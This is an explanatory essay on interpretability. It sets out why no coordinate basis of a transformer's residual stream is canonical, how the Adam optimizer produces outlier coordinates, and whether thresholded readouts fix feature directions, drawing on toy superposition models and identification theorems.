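# Privileged coordinates and privileged feature directions in neural networks

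## Residual stream, basis, dictionary and the two claims about them

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token, which it updates layer by layer. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer such networks into parts a person can understand. Much of this work starts from the hypothesis that properties of the text ("this noun is plural", "this passage is French") correspond to directions in the space of those vectors. Rotating all the directions in this space together, and adjusting the weights to match, gives a network with identical behaviour. Some directions could still belong to the network itself, and the dispute is over what, other than behaviour, might single them out.

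### The residual stream

The vector a transformer keeps for each token is its *residual stream*, written h. Its width d runs from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The network is a stack of blocks, each with two parts: an attention layer, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each token separately. In the notation of *MoRFI* (2026), lightly simplified, one block computes

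m = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h′ = m + MLP(Norm(m))

where Norm rescales the vector to a standard size. Both parts only ever add to the stream, so at any depth h is the token's starting vector plus the output of every layer so far. At the end a last matrix, the unembedding, turns h into scores for the next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and layers use it to pass information to later layers.

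Layers read from the stream and write to it through matrices. In an MLP layer, each hidden unit, or *neuron*, takes the inner product of h with a *read direction* r, adds a constant c, and applies a nonlinearity. If the nonlinearity is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, the result is a = ReLU(r·h + c). This is a *thresholded readout*, because when c is negative, the neuron outputs zero unless h extends far enough along r. The layer then multiplies the neuron's *write direction*, a second vector that can differ from r, by a and adds the result to the stream. Elhage and colleagues found some neurons whose read and write directions are nearly opposite, and suggested that these neurons may be erasing information. Attention heads also read and write through matrices, but each head works in a smaller space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions.

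Far more neurons write to the residual stream than it has dimensions. An MLP layer typically has four neurons for each dimension of the stream, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have written to it.

### Bases and dictionaries

A *coordinate basis* is a set of d mutually perpendicular unit directions (an "orthonormal" set). Each basis gives exactly one way to write h as d numbers. The numbers in the computer's memory come from one basis, and rotating that basis gives another.

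A *dictionary* is a looser thing: a set of candidate *feature directions* w₁, …, wₙ, each supposed to stand for one property of the input. The hypothesis is that

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

where fᵢ is the value of property i on the current input. (What counts as a "feature" is unsettled. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three working definitions and avoided committing to any of them.) Nothing requires n to equal d. If n is larger, the dictionary is *overcomplete*: its members cannot all be perpendicular, and infinitely many combinations of them rebuild the same h. Choosing among those combinations takes some further principle, usually *sparsity*, a preference for combinations with few nonzero terms.

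In *superposition*, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that stores two features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is independently 1 with a small probability p and 0 otherwise. Reading f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h) gives the right answer unless both features are on, which happens with probability p². At p = 5%, this readout accounts for about 95% of the variance of each feature, while the best linear readout accounts for half, no matter how rare the features are. One dimension can therefore hold two usable features, with occasional errors, if the readout is nonlinear.

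Trained networks do this too, at least small ones. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained toy models to compress 20 synthetic features into 5 dimensions and reconstruct them with a ReLU. When the features were dense, the models kept only the five most important ones. As the features became sparser, the models kept more of them, in overlapping directions. The researchers considered it very unclear how much of this carries over to large language models.

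To estimate a dictionary for a real model, researchers usually train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small separate network, on recorded activations. Its encoder computes z = α(W_enc h + b_enc), where the nonlinearity α sets most entries of z (the *latents*) to zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation as W_dec z + b_dec. W_dec usually has far more than d columns, which serve as the candidate feature directions.

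Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, raises the concern that an SAE might impose a new coordinate system that merely makes the activations easier to describe, rather than recover features that the network uses.

### Privileged, canonical, identifiable

Both possibilities in Levine's question can produce a tidy dictionary, so it helps to fix some vocabulary for telling them apart.

A direction, or a set of directions, is *privileged* if something other than the analyst's choice singles it out. That something needs a name every time, because there are several candidates and they can disagree:

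- Architecture. ReLU acts on an MLP layer's hidden units one at a time, so it treats the axes of that layer differently from mixtures of them. In the residual stream, *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) points to an unembedding that training holds fixed, and to normalization layers with a separate gain for each coordinate.
- The optimizer. A few coordinates of the stream often carry far larger values than the rest, though the architecture gives little reason for it. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, ruled out normalization and numerical precision as causes and provisionally blamed Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each stored weight.
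- Data statistics. If each input involves only a few features, activations will bunch along some directions and avoid others.
- Downstream computation. Later layers read some directions and ignore others.

Different directions in the same network can be privileged for different reasons. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) contrasts the coordinate axes, which training privileges permanently, with the direction of the model's current prediction, which depends on content and changes with each generated token.

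A *canonical* set of directions is privileged and also unique, apart from harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling the directions. For example, *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) proves that shuffling an SAE's latents leaves the training objective unchanged, so a label such as "latent 4,071" is meaningful only within its own SAE.

The general form of this idea is *identifiability up to a group*. Evidence identifies a dictionary up to a group of transformations if every other dictionary that fits the evidence equally well can be obtained from it by a transformation in that group. Identification up to permutation and rescaling is nearly everything one could want, because it fixes the directions themselves. Identification up to rotation is much weaker. If the evidence fixes two perpendicular directions only up to rotation within their plane, it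 determines the plane but not where in the plane they lie.

### The two claims

With these terms, two claims that often travel together come apart.

**Claim 1: no orthonormal basis of the residual stream is canonical.** For any rotation R, we can replace every activation h with Rh and change every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream to compensate. The new network computes the same function in different coordinates, so the function does not determine a preferred basis. *ARO* (2026) explains that this result is exact for transformers with a suitable normalization layer. The Adam optimizer may still favour the stored coordinates, but that privilege would come from training and not from the network's function.

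**Claim 2: no set of feature directions is canonical.** For any dictionary that describes a network with fixed weights and activations, there is another that could equally well be called the network's features. The two differ by more than the order and scale of their directions.

Claim 1 is about relabelling the whole system. Claim 2 is about swapping the dictionary while the network stays where it is.

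*Co-rotation* is the joint rotation of a network's activations, dictionary and weights by the same rotation R. If h is a sum of terms fᵢwᵢ, then Rh is the sum of fᵢ(Rwᵢ), with the same coefficients. Inner products don't change, because (Rr)·(Rh) = r·h, so the angles between feature directions stay the same and every thresholded readout gives the same output as before. Co-rotation therefore preserves every relation between the dictionary and the network that inner products can express. If a dictionary was canonical for the original network because of such relations, its rotated copy is canonical for the rotated network.

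For example, suppose a two-dimensional residual stream h has feature 1 along its first axis and feature 2 along its second, and two later neurons compute ReLU(h₁ − 0.5) and ReLU(h₂ − 0.5). If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, then h = (1, 0) and the neurons output 0.5 and 0.

Co-rotating by 45 degrees moves the stream, the direction of feature 1 and the first neuron's read direction to about (0.71, 0.71). The neurons still output 0.5 and 0, and the activation still consists of one active feature. Shi and colleagues use the same kind of rotation to distinguish superposition from *polysemanticity*, the tendency of a unit to respond to several unrelated properties. After the rotation, each coordinate of the stream responds to both features, but the feature directions are still perpendicular.

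Now suppose we rotate only the dictionary, to w₁′ = (0.71, 0.71) and w₂′ = (−0.71, 0.71), and leave the network unchanged. The same activation is now 0.71w₁′ − 0.71w₂′. The sum reconstructs h perfectly, but one active property now takes two active entries to represent, and whether the first neuron fires depends on both coefficients. Claim 2 concerns whether this second dictionary is worse than the first, and claim 1 has no bearing on that question.

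Reconstruction alone can't single out one dictionary either. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) works out the general linear case. Let W be a decoder with perpendicular unit columns, so that its latents are Wᵀh and its reconstruction is WWᵀh. Replacing W by WQ, for any rotation Q, leaves the reconstruction of every input unchanged, because WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ. A linear probe (a simple predictor trained on the latents) does equally well after the replacement if it can use all the latents, but may do worse if it can use only a few, because the rotation can spread one latent's information over several. So if exact reconstruction is the only evidence, claim 2 is correct for such decoders, because that evidence identifies the dictionary only up to rotation. An argument against claim 2 needs something more, such as sparsity or what later layers do with the activations.

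A rotation argument would establish claim 2 if the activations were spread equally in all directions and later layers treated all directions alike. One could then rotate the dictionary by itself, and nothing about the network would distinguish the old dictionary from the new one. Such a rotation would be a symmetry of one particular network, whereas claim 1 rests on something weaker, a rotation that turns one network into a different network with the same behaviour.

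Conversely, keeping the unembedding fixed during training can determine the stream's coordinates, which rules out the free rotation behind claim 1. Even then, the features may not lie in any determinate set of directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues note that a privileged basis does not guarantee that features align with it.

### "No basis in which the network is thinking"

The word "basis" can easily blur these distinctions, as it did in a comment thread on an online forum. The original post proposed rotating each layer's activations until a local change in them had only local effects on the output. One commenter objected that if the superposition hypothesis is true and features are sparse enough, there is "no basis in which the network is thinking in", so no rotation could match neurons to features one to one. Someone replied that there would be such a basis, but it would not match human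 concepts. On this view, if a network used a single feature for dog heads and car fronts because the two never appear together in its training data, they would be the same thing for that network.

The commenter replied with an example similar to the one-dimensional code above, in which a single number carries two quantities that are never both nonzero and a decoder can still tell them apart. The other writer accepted the example but still wanted "the basis that network itself uses for thinking" rather than the most interpretable one. The commenter then asked how strictly the other writer meant "basis", since finding the set of features a network uses is a different task from finding a basis.

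That question seems to me the right one to press, because each side was correct about a different object.

A basis of a d-dimensional space has d vectors, so if a network has more features than dimensions, no rotation can give each feature its own basis vector. This rules out a *basis* of features but leaves open whether some overcomplete *dictionary* is the network's own, the view defended in the reply. The commenter later described the objection as a caution against looking for an interpretable basis, not against every search for a sparse description.

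### The positions

Claim 1 has wide support because adjusting the weights around the residual stream can cancel any rotation of it, so the network's function does not depend on a particular coordinate basis. There are four main views on claim 2.

- Thresholds fix the feature directions, because a readout that suppresses small values can separate features along some directions (five of them arranged as a pentagon in a plane, for instance) and fails on mixtures of them.
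- Sparse activations fix the feature directions, because if each input uses only a few features, the statistics of the activations are enough to reveal which directions those features lie along.
- No dictionary is canonical, because different dictionaries can describe the same activations about equally well, and the choice among them depends on the analyst's purpose.
- The network's own neurons are the canonical directions, because the nonlinearity acts on them one by one, and a learned dictionary only adds a layer of description on top.

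## The case that no coordinate basis of the residual stream is canonical

The argument for claim 1 takes a few lines of algebra, but explaining why the stored coordinates of real models still look special takes longer.

### Rotating a network without changing it

Let R be an orthogonal matrix, that is, a rotation or reflection. Its transpose undoes it, so RᵀR = I, the identity. Now change the network in three ways:

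- multiply every token's starting vector by R
- replace each matrix A that reads from the stream with ARᵀ
- replace each matrix B that writes to the stream with RB

Ignore normalization for the moment. Where the old stream held h, the new one holds Rh. The first layer reads ARᵀRh = Ah, which is what it received before, so its internal computation gives the same result a. It then writes RBa, and the stream becomes

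Rh + RBa = R(h + Ba)

which is the old stream, rotated. The next layer is in the same position as the first, and so on up to the unembedding U, which becomes URᵀ and gives the same scores for the next token. All layers have to share one R, because they all add to the same sum. The trick doesn't work on an MLP's hidden layer, where the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately.

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) proved this and used it to shrink models. The method rotates the activations to align the coordinates with the directions of greatest variance, then deletes the coordinates with the least variance. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on zero-shot tasks. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the same symmetry to remove unusually large coordinates before compressing a model to 4-bit numbers. Researchers often call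 the symmetry a "gauge", a physics term for a redundancy in the description of a system. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) develops the comparison in detail.

### What normalization permits

So far the derivation requires only that R have an inverse. Without normalization, any invertible matrix S could replace R, with S⁻¹ replacing Rᵀ, even if S stretches or shears the space. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) works through the cases because they limit what an attacker can learn. Someone who sees only a model's outputs can recover its last matrix at best up to this symmetry.

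Real transformers normalize the stream before a layer uses it. RMSNorm, the simpler of the two common methods, divides the vector by its length (up to a constant). A rotation doesn't change lengths, so Norm(Rh) = R·Norm(h) and the derivation still holds. A non-uniform stretch changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors, so it no longer cancels. The remaining allowed changes of basis are rotations and reflections, plus a uniform rescaling of the whole stream, which the division removes.

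RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. These gains don't tie the network to its coordinates, because they form a diagonal matrix G that the next reading matrix A can absorb. Once AG replaces A and the gain is removed, the rotation works as before. If no gain is zero, the rotation also works with the gain left in place, using AGRᵀG⁻¹ as the new reading matrix.

LayerNorm, the older method, first subtracts the mean of the coordinates from each coordinate. This removes the component of h along the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1), so R must keep that direction fixed, up to sign. The architecture therefore singles out a direction, but no layer receives the component of h along it. Ashkboos and colleagues fold the mean subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream. This gives an RMSNorm network with the same outputs, for which R can again be any rotation.

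| Normalization | Changes of coordinates that preserve the function | Do angles keep their meaning? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Any invertible matrix | No |
| RMSNorm | Rotations and reflections, plus one overall rescaling | Yes |
| LayerNorm | The same, if they also fix the all-ones direction up to sign | Yes |

### When angles lose their meaning

Interpretability papers often report the angle between feature directions, for instance that two of them are nearly perpendicular. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, but the shear that sends (x, y) to (x − y, y) turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. A network without normalization could be rewritten in the new coordinates and would still compute the same function, so the function would not determine the angle.

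An invertible change of basis S preserves the dot product between a read direction and a write direction. If S maps a write direction w to Sw, the read direction r must become (S⁻¹)ᵀr to compensate, and r·w stays the same. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that researchers routinely mix the two kinds of direction. The weights of a linear probe form a read direction, while a steering vector, which researchers add to the stream to change a model's behaviour, is a write direction. Because both are lists of d numbers, researchers can easily compare them by angle or use one as the other. Yao and colleagues prove that no conversion between them is consistent under all invertible maps. A conversion needs an inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles.

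With RMSNorm, the ordinary inner product is suitable for the residual stream, but not for every part of the network. An attention head computes how much one token draws on another from the inner product of a query vector and a key vector. Multiplying all of a head's queries by an invertible matrix Λ and all its keys by (Λ⁻¹)ᵀ leaves every attention score unchanged, but can change the angles between keys. The rotary position encodings in many current models restrict Λ, but not enough to fix these angles. Yao and colleagues give the example of KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys according to the angles between them. It can discard different tokens in two copies of a model that compute the same function.

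The same freedom exists at the output. The probability of each next token depends only on inner products between the context's final vector λ and the tokens' unembedding vectors γ. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that for any invertible A, replacing γ with Aγ and λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ leaves every probability unchanged. The probabilities alone therefore can't determine the right inner product.

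Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed a way to choose one. They call two concepts *causally separable* if every combination of their values gives a well-defined output, as with the language of a word and the gender it refers to. A *causal inner product* is one that makes the directions of any two causally separable concepts perpendicular. A concrete version uses Σ, the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors:

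⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀΣ⁻¹γ′

Changing coordinates by A turns Σ into AΣAᵀ, and the factors of A cancel, so the value is the same in every coordinate system. Equivalently, as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains, one can whiten the vectors by multiplying each γ by Σ^(−1/2) and then use ordinary angles.

The evidence for this choice is weaker than it first looks, because Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, found the predicted orthogonality practically everywhere, including where it should not appear. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal anyway, and whitening can add to the effect. The framework also identifies concepts through pairs of tokens, but *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that a concept like truthfulness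 has no specific pairs.

Even if the causal inner product is right, it would fix lengths and angles but not axes, because one can still rotate the whitened space freely. It would reduce the symmetry from all invertible maps to rotations, as RMSNorm already does for the residual stream.

### Outlier coordinates

If the coordinates are arbitrary, a large feature should spread over all d of them, contributing about 1/√d of its size to each, which is under 3% for a stream of width 1,280. But Tim Dettmers found coordinates in large transformers with values up to 20 times larger than any others.

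Elhage, Lasenby and Olah looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model of width 1,280. They ran about 131,000 tokens through it and counted the coordinates whose absolute value ever exceeded 6. A typical layer had 20 to 60.

They also wanted a measure without an arbitrary threshold, and chose *kurtosis*, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are:

kurtosis = mean of (x − μ)⁴ ÷ (mean of (x − μ)²)²

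Here x runs over the coordinates of one activation vector and μ is their mean. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If every feature lay along a random direction, the coordinates of their sum would look like Gaussian samples, so the kurtosis, averaged over many tokens, should be about 3. In the stored coordinates it was far higher. When the researchers applied a random rotation to the same activations, it dropped to almost exactly 3. (A value above 3 is evidence of privileged coordinates, but a value of 3 doesn't rule them out, since the features themselves might have Gaussian values.)

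To test whether normalization caused the heavy tails, the researchers replaced LayerNorm with an RMSNorm that has one gain for the whole vector, so that nothing in the forward computation depended on the coordinates. The model performed as well as before, and the tails were, if anything, heavier. They also tested the derivation above on this network by multiplying all its weights by a random R or its transpose. The loss changed by much less than it does between training runs with different random seeds, so rounding errors, another possible cause of the tails, made almost no difference to the forward pass.

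The most informative experiment trained two models with rotations built in. The first had the same fixed random rotation between the stream and every layer, so the layers computed in one basis and the stream carried their outputs in another. In the second, every read and write had its own rotation. Both trained essentially as well as the original, and the stream's kurtosis was about 3 in both. But in the model with the shared rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the MLP layers' inputs, after the rotation back into the layers' own basis. With independent rotations, only small tails remained. So the outliers appear in the coordinates in which the layers store their weights, and they become large only when many layers share those coordinates.

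### Adam and other causes

That pattern suggests that the optimizer is the cause. Adam divides the running average of each weight's gradient by the typical size of that weight's gradients. On the first step, this leaves only the sign of each gradient.

Adam's path depends on the choice of coordinates, unlike that of plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). SGD takes a step in proportion to (3, 1), and Adam takes one in proportion to (1, 1). Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees turns the gradient into about (1.41, 2.83). Adam steps along (1, 1) again, but in the original coordinates that step is about (1.41, 0), while SGD's is still along (3, 1).

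Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, shows that reordering coordinates or flipping their signs leaves Adam's behaviour unchanged, but a general rotation does not. Singh tested this inside attention heads rather than in the stream, by training two copies of a transformer that differed only by a rotation of each head's queries and keys. Gradient descent kept the copies equivalent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their combined query-key matrices differed by 56%. Muon and Shampoo, two optimizers that treat each weight matrix as a whole, also kept the copies equivalent.

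Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspected that the Adam optimizer made the residual stream's basis privileged, but they did not try replacing it. Two other researchers later tried this with a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of the activations rose above 100. With SGD plus momentum, it stayed around 0. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which was practical only because the model was so small.

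*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with a 130-million-parameter GPT-2-style model. The kurtosis was 140 with Adam, about 70 with RMSProp (which also scales each weight's updates separately), 5 with SGD plus momentum and 3.2 with plain SGD. The paper also introduced OrthoAdam, which applies a fixed random rotation to each gradient, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. OrthoAdam and a modified softmax that lets attention heads attend to nothing together reduced the kurtosis of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from about 350 to 3, with no loss in prediction quality.

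The outliers also seem to shrink as Adam becomes more like SGD. Adam adds a small constant ε to the divisor, and a larger ε makes its steps more like those of SGD. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found that raising ε reduced the outliers in 130-million-parameter transformers.

Adam is probably sufficient but not necessary to produce outliers in the models Kaul and colleagues studied. When they kept OrthoAdam but brought back LayerNorm, the kurtosis rose to 188. It rose to 381 with a separate RMSNorm gain for each coordinate, and to 323 with ordinary softmax. The first two results are expected, because both kinds of normalization give each coordinate its own gain. The softmax result is more puzzling, because attention scores don't depend on the stream's coordinates. In a Llama-style model, OrthoAdam without the modified softmax left the kurtosis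 at about 170, no better than with ordinary Adam.

Adam may also benefit from the stored coordinates. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that Adam trains worse after a random rotation of the whole parameter space, but that the harm is smaller if the rotation stays within layers. This result concerns the coordinates of the weights and doesn't show that the stream needs a particular basis. OrthoAdam rotates the gradients of each weight matrix separately, and the resulting models predict text as well as those trained with Adam.

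### Do the coordinates carry meaning?

A coordinate can have large values without being meaningful. Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates have outliers whatever the input, and suspect that these outliers are by-products of the optimizer and don't correspond to any feature of the text.

*Bag of Dims* (Nalagatla, 2026) offers a better case for the stored coordinates. Nalagatla fed each vocabulary token to a model on its own and recorded only whether each coordinate was positive or negative. For a category such as animals, Nalagatla used 50 example tokens to find which coordinates have a typical sign, then scored each new token by the share of those signs it matched. In four language models, this detected 175 categories with an average AUC of 0.97 to 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a random member of the category outscores a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance.) A trained linear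 probe's AUC was only 0.018 higher. Flipping a category's signs mid-computation made the model less likely to produce that category's tokens, while flipping as many random coordinates did almost nothing. In untrained copies of two of the models, the method detected none of the categories.

So training puts category information into the signs, but it's less clear that the stored coordinates show it better than any others would. In a randomly oriented basis, two vectors at an angle of θ degrees have the same sign on a fraction 1 − θ/180 of the coordinates, on average. Counting matching signs therefore roughly measures the angle between the vectors. Since rotations preserve angles, the method should also work in randomly rotated coordinates, perhaps almost as well.

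Other results also suggest directions that spread over the whole basis. Each feature that Nalagatla found without labels used about 900 of one model's 2,560 coordinates, and the sign flips had no effect until they covered some 200 to 500 coordinates. Which coordinates pair with which concepts changes from layer to layer, with no more overlap than expected by chance.

The main experiments lack a control that runs the same test on the same trained model in rotated coordinates. They compare trained models with untrained ones, which shows that the structure is learned but not that it is aligned with the axes. If the best single coordinates separated the categories much worse after a rotation, that would be good evidence that training privileges the stored coordinates. Nalagatla describes the sign structure as an emergent property of training and does not claim that the standard basis is unique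 or optimal.

### What is left of claim 1

Claim 1 would stand even if that control favoured the stored coordinates. Rotating a trained model's weights produces a copy that gives the same outputs, but without the outliers or any special role that single coordinates had in the original. Neither property is therefore necessary to compute the function.

Training doesn't seem to require a particular basis either. The models with rotations between their layers learned as well as the original. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* describes 12-layer models trained with an added penalty that pushed the earlier layers' activations to be uncorrelated along the axes of a basis chosen randomly in advance. The models adopted that basis and performed no worse on downstream tasks.

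Yao and colleagues accept the objection that researchers study a particular trained network, not the abstract function it computes. The geometry of a given set of weights is a fact about those weights, and someone compressing the model or looking for traces of its optimizer has good reason to study it. But they argue that anyone who attributes the geometry to something more general than one training run has to show that it is stable across seeds and runs.

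Even for one set of weights, outliers identify too few coordinates to define a canonical basis. In the model that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah studied, a typical layer has outliers in at most 60 or so of its 1,280 coordinates. Rotating the other 1,220 or so among themselves would leave the outliers unchanged.

Claim 1 is also compatible with privileged directions that do not correspond to any coordinate axis, such as the unembedding's direction for each token. Guda (2026) finds that the direction of the token a model is about to predict lies about 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes along which activations vary between prompts, and co-rotation does not change that angle.

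## The case that thresholds fix the feature directions

A threshold can privilege a direction unrelated to the coordinate axes. A neuron switches on at a flat boundary perpendicular to its read direction r. Co-rotation turns that boundary along with everything else, but rotating only our list of feature directions leaves it in place. The threshold objection to claim 2 relies on that difference.

### Five features in a plane

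The simplest example comes from the toy models of superposition, in which Elhage and colleagues squeezed five features of varying importance into two dimensions. The model computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

and training pushes x′ towards x. Column wᵢ of W is the direction of feature i, and the same vector serves as the read direction for output i. As in the larger version with 20 features, the model kept more features as they became sparser. When each was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposite pairs. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

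In an idealised pentagon, the five directions are unit vectors 72 degrees apart. Every output has a bias of −0.31, although the trained models learn their own biases. If feature 1 has value 1 and the others are zero, then h = w₁. The inner product of h is 1 with w₁, 0.309 with each of the two neighbouring directions, and −0.809 with each of the two far ones. After adding the bias and applying the ReLU, output 1 is 0.69 and the other four are zero.

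The threshold lowers the active feature's output from 1 to 0.69, but without it each neighbour's output would be 0.31 instead of 0. On this input the threshold cuts the total squared error from 0.19 to 0.10. In the analysis by Elhage and colleagues, when feature i is on alone, its overlap with feature j adds (wᵢ·wⱼ)² to a linear model's error. In the ReLU model the overlap adds only ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ)², which is zero for every pair in this pentagon. The linear model therefore never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions, and in their experiments it didn't store more.

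The pentagon code fails for some pairs of features, and it is a good code only because those pairs are rarely on together. Features 1 and 2 can be on together without trouble, because each of their directions has an inner product of 1.31 with h, as Levine notes for the same figure, and subtracting the threshold leaves almost exactly 1. But w₁ + w₃ equals 0.62w₂, so when features 1 and 3 are on, only output 2 fires, at 0.31. No other readout could tell from h alone that features 1 and 3 are on, because feature 2 with value 0.62 produces the same activation.

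### Rotating everything, then only the dictionary

Take the input with only feature 1 on and try some rotations.

| What rotates | Inner products with h | Outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Everything, by 20 degrees | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Read directions only, by 36 degrees | 0.81, −0.31, −1, −0.31, 0.81 | 0.50, 0, 0, 0, 0.50 |
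| Read directions only, by 72 degrees | 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.69 |

Co-rotation by any angle has no effect, because it leaves every inner product in WᵀW unchanged.

Turning the read directions alone by 36 degrees puts h midway between two of them. Two outputs now fire at half strength for one active feature, so the model computes a different function. Smaller turns do damage too: at 10 degrees, one neighbour already leaks 0.16. A turn of 72 degrees maps the pentagon onto itself. The outputs have swapped labels, but the set of directions is the same as before, so the thresholds identify it up to permutation. (That symmetry comes from the even spacing. A lopsided set of five directions would usually have no such rotation.)

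This suggests a test for any proposed set of feature directions:

1. Co-rotate the network and the dictionary. Whatever changes was a fact about the stored coordinates and can't count as evidence about features.
2. Rotate the dictionary alone. If some relation between the dictionary and the network now fails, except when the rotation merely reorders the set, that relation privileges the directions.

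In the pentagon, the relation is that one active feature produces one active output. This still holds when the dictionary and the network's read directions rotate together, but not when only one of them rotates. Turning the dictionary one way in step 2 has the same effect as turning the read directions the other way, because only the angle between them matters.

How tightly the thresholds constrain the directions depends on what counts as a failure. With a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.31, the read directions could turn by up to 12 degrees before a second output fired, and output 1 would drop only from 0.50 to 0.48. So knowing which outputs fire can leave the directions partly undetermined, and fixing them fully requires the exact output values over many inputs.

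### Kinks and curvature

The pentagon has a known dictionary and a separate output for each feature. The argument also works when neither is available and we see only a weighted sum of thresholded readouts:

f(h) = a₁σ(w₁·h + b₁) + … + aₙσ(wₙ·h + bₙ)

If σ is ReLU, f has a kink along every hyperplane wᵢ·h + bᵢ = 0 and is linear in the regions between them. Crossing one of these hyperplanes changes the gradient of f by aᵢwᵢ, up to sign, so we can recover the directions from the kinks. In the pentagon, the kinks are five lines, each 0.31 from the origin, and a rotated dictionary would have them in different places. We can't tell from a kink which side of it the neuron is active on. Since ReLU(t) = t + ReLU(−t), reversing a neuron changes f only by a linear term, which other parts of the network could supply.

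Many transformers use a smooth nonlinearity, for which the second derivative takes over from the kinks:

∇²f(h) = a₁σ″(w₁·h + b₁)w₁w₁ᵀ + … + aₙσ″(wₙ·h + bₙ)wₙwₙᵀ

Each wᵢwᵢᵀ is a matrix built from a single direction, and its coefficient depends on h only through wᵢ·h. Changing h therefore scales each term separately. If there are two directions and they are perpendicular, one measurement of the matrix is usually enough to identify them, because they are the eigenvectors of the matrix whenever its two coefficients differ.

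When there are more read directions than input dimensions, one second-derivative matrix isn't enough to identify them, but several matrices together may be. In *Finite Sample Identification of Wide Shallow Neural Networks with Biases*, Fornasier, Klock and colleagues (2022) estimate the second derivative at many random points, find the space of matrices that these estimates span, and search that space for matrices of the form uuᵀ. For D inputs and m neurons, they prove that a procedure of this type recovers all read directions and biases with high probability, provided D is large and m(log m)² is at most a constant times D². They assume that the read directions are random and the biases are small. They also assume, without proof, that the second derivatives contain enough information about every neuron.

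The method fails when the neurons' matrices span the whole space of symmetric D×D matrices, because every direction then passes the search. That space has about D²/2 dimensions, and in the plane three neurons are enough to span it. The method would therefore fail on a smooth version of the pentagon, although other methods might still recover its directions.

Being nonlinear is not sufficient. If σ(t) = t², then σ″ is constant, the second derivative is the same everywhere, and moving h reveals nothing new. For any two perpendicular unit vectors u and v in the plane,

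(u·h)² + (v·h)² = |h|²

so every orthonormal pair gives the same function. Unequal weights help less than one might hope, since

2x² + y² = (x + 0.71y)² + (x − 0.71y)²

The axes are the only perpendicular pair that works here, but nothing in the function requires features to be perpendicular. Even with that requirement, a quadratic could single out at most d directions, which is too few for a network in superposition.

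Higher powers can fail to fix the directions in the same way. *A representation problem for smooth sums of ridge functions* (2020) restates a known result that any polynomial of degree k − 1 in two variables is a sum of one-variable polynomials along any k directions, provided no two are parallel. Each term is a ridge function, meaning it depends on h only through one inner product. If the pentagon's five neurons responded with polynomials of degree four or less, any other five directions, no two of them parallel, could therefore replace theirs, given suitable polynomials. This argument doesn't apply to ReLU, which has a kink and so isn't a polynomial.

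### What the theorems require

The most general result for a single layer is recent. Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, studies sums of ridge functions

f(x) = σ₁(v₁·x) + … + σₙ(vₙ·x)

in which every direction may have its own unknown response σᵢ, and n may exceed the dimension. A researcher can choose any x and observe f(x) with a small error. Liu proves that an efficient algorithm can find, up to sign and a chosen accuracy, every direction whose response differs noticeably from a straight line. There are two main conditions:

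- The responses have bounded slope.
- No two directions are nearly parallel.

Unlike earlier results, the theorem doesn't require the directions to be nearly perpendicular or the response to be ReLU.

The proof uses the Fourier transform. A function that depends only on v·x has a transform that is nonzero only on the line through the origin along v. The transform of the sum is therefore nonzero only on n such lines. The algorithm finds these lines by fixing one coordinate at a time and discarding candidates that have almost no Fourier weight.

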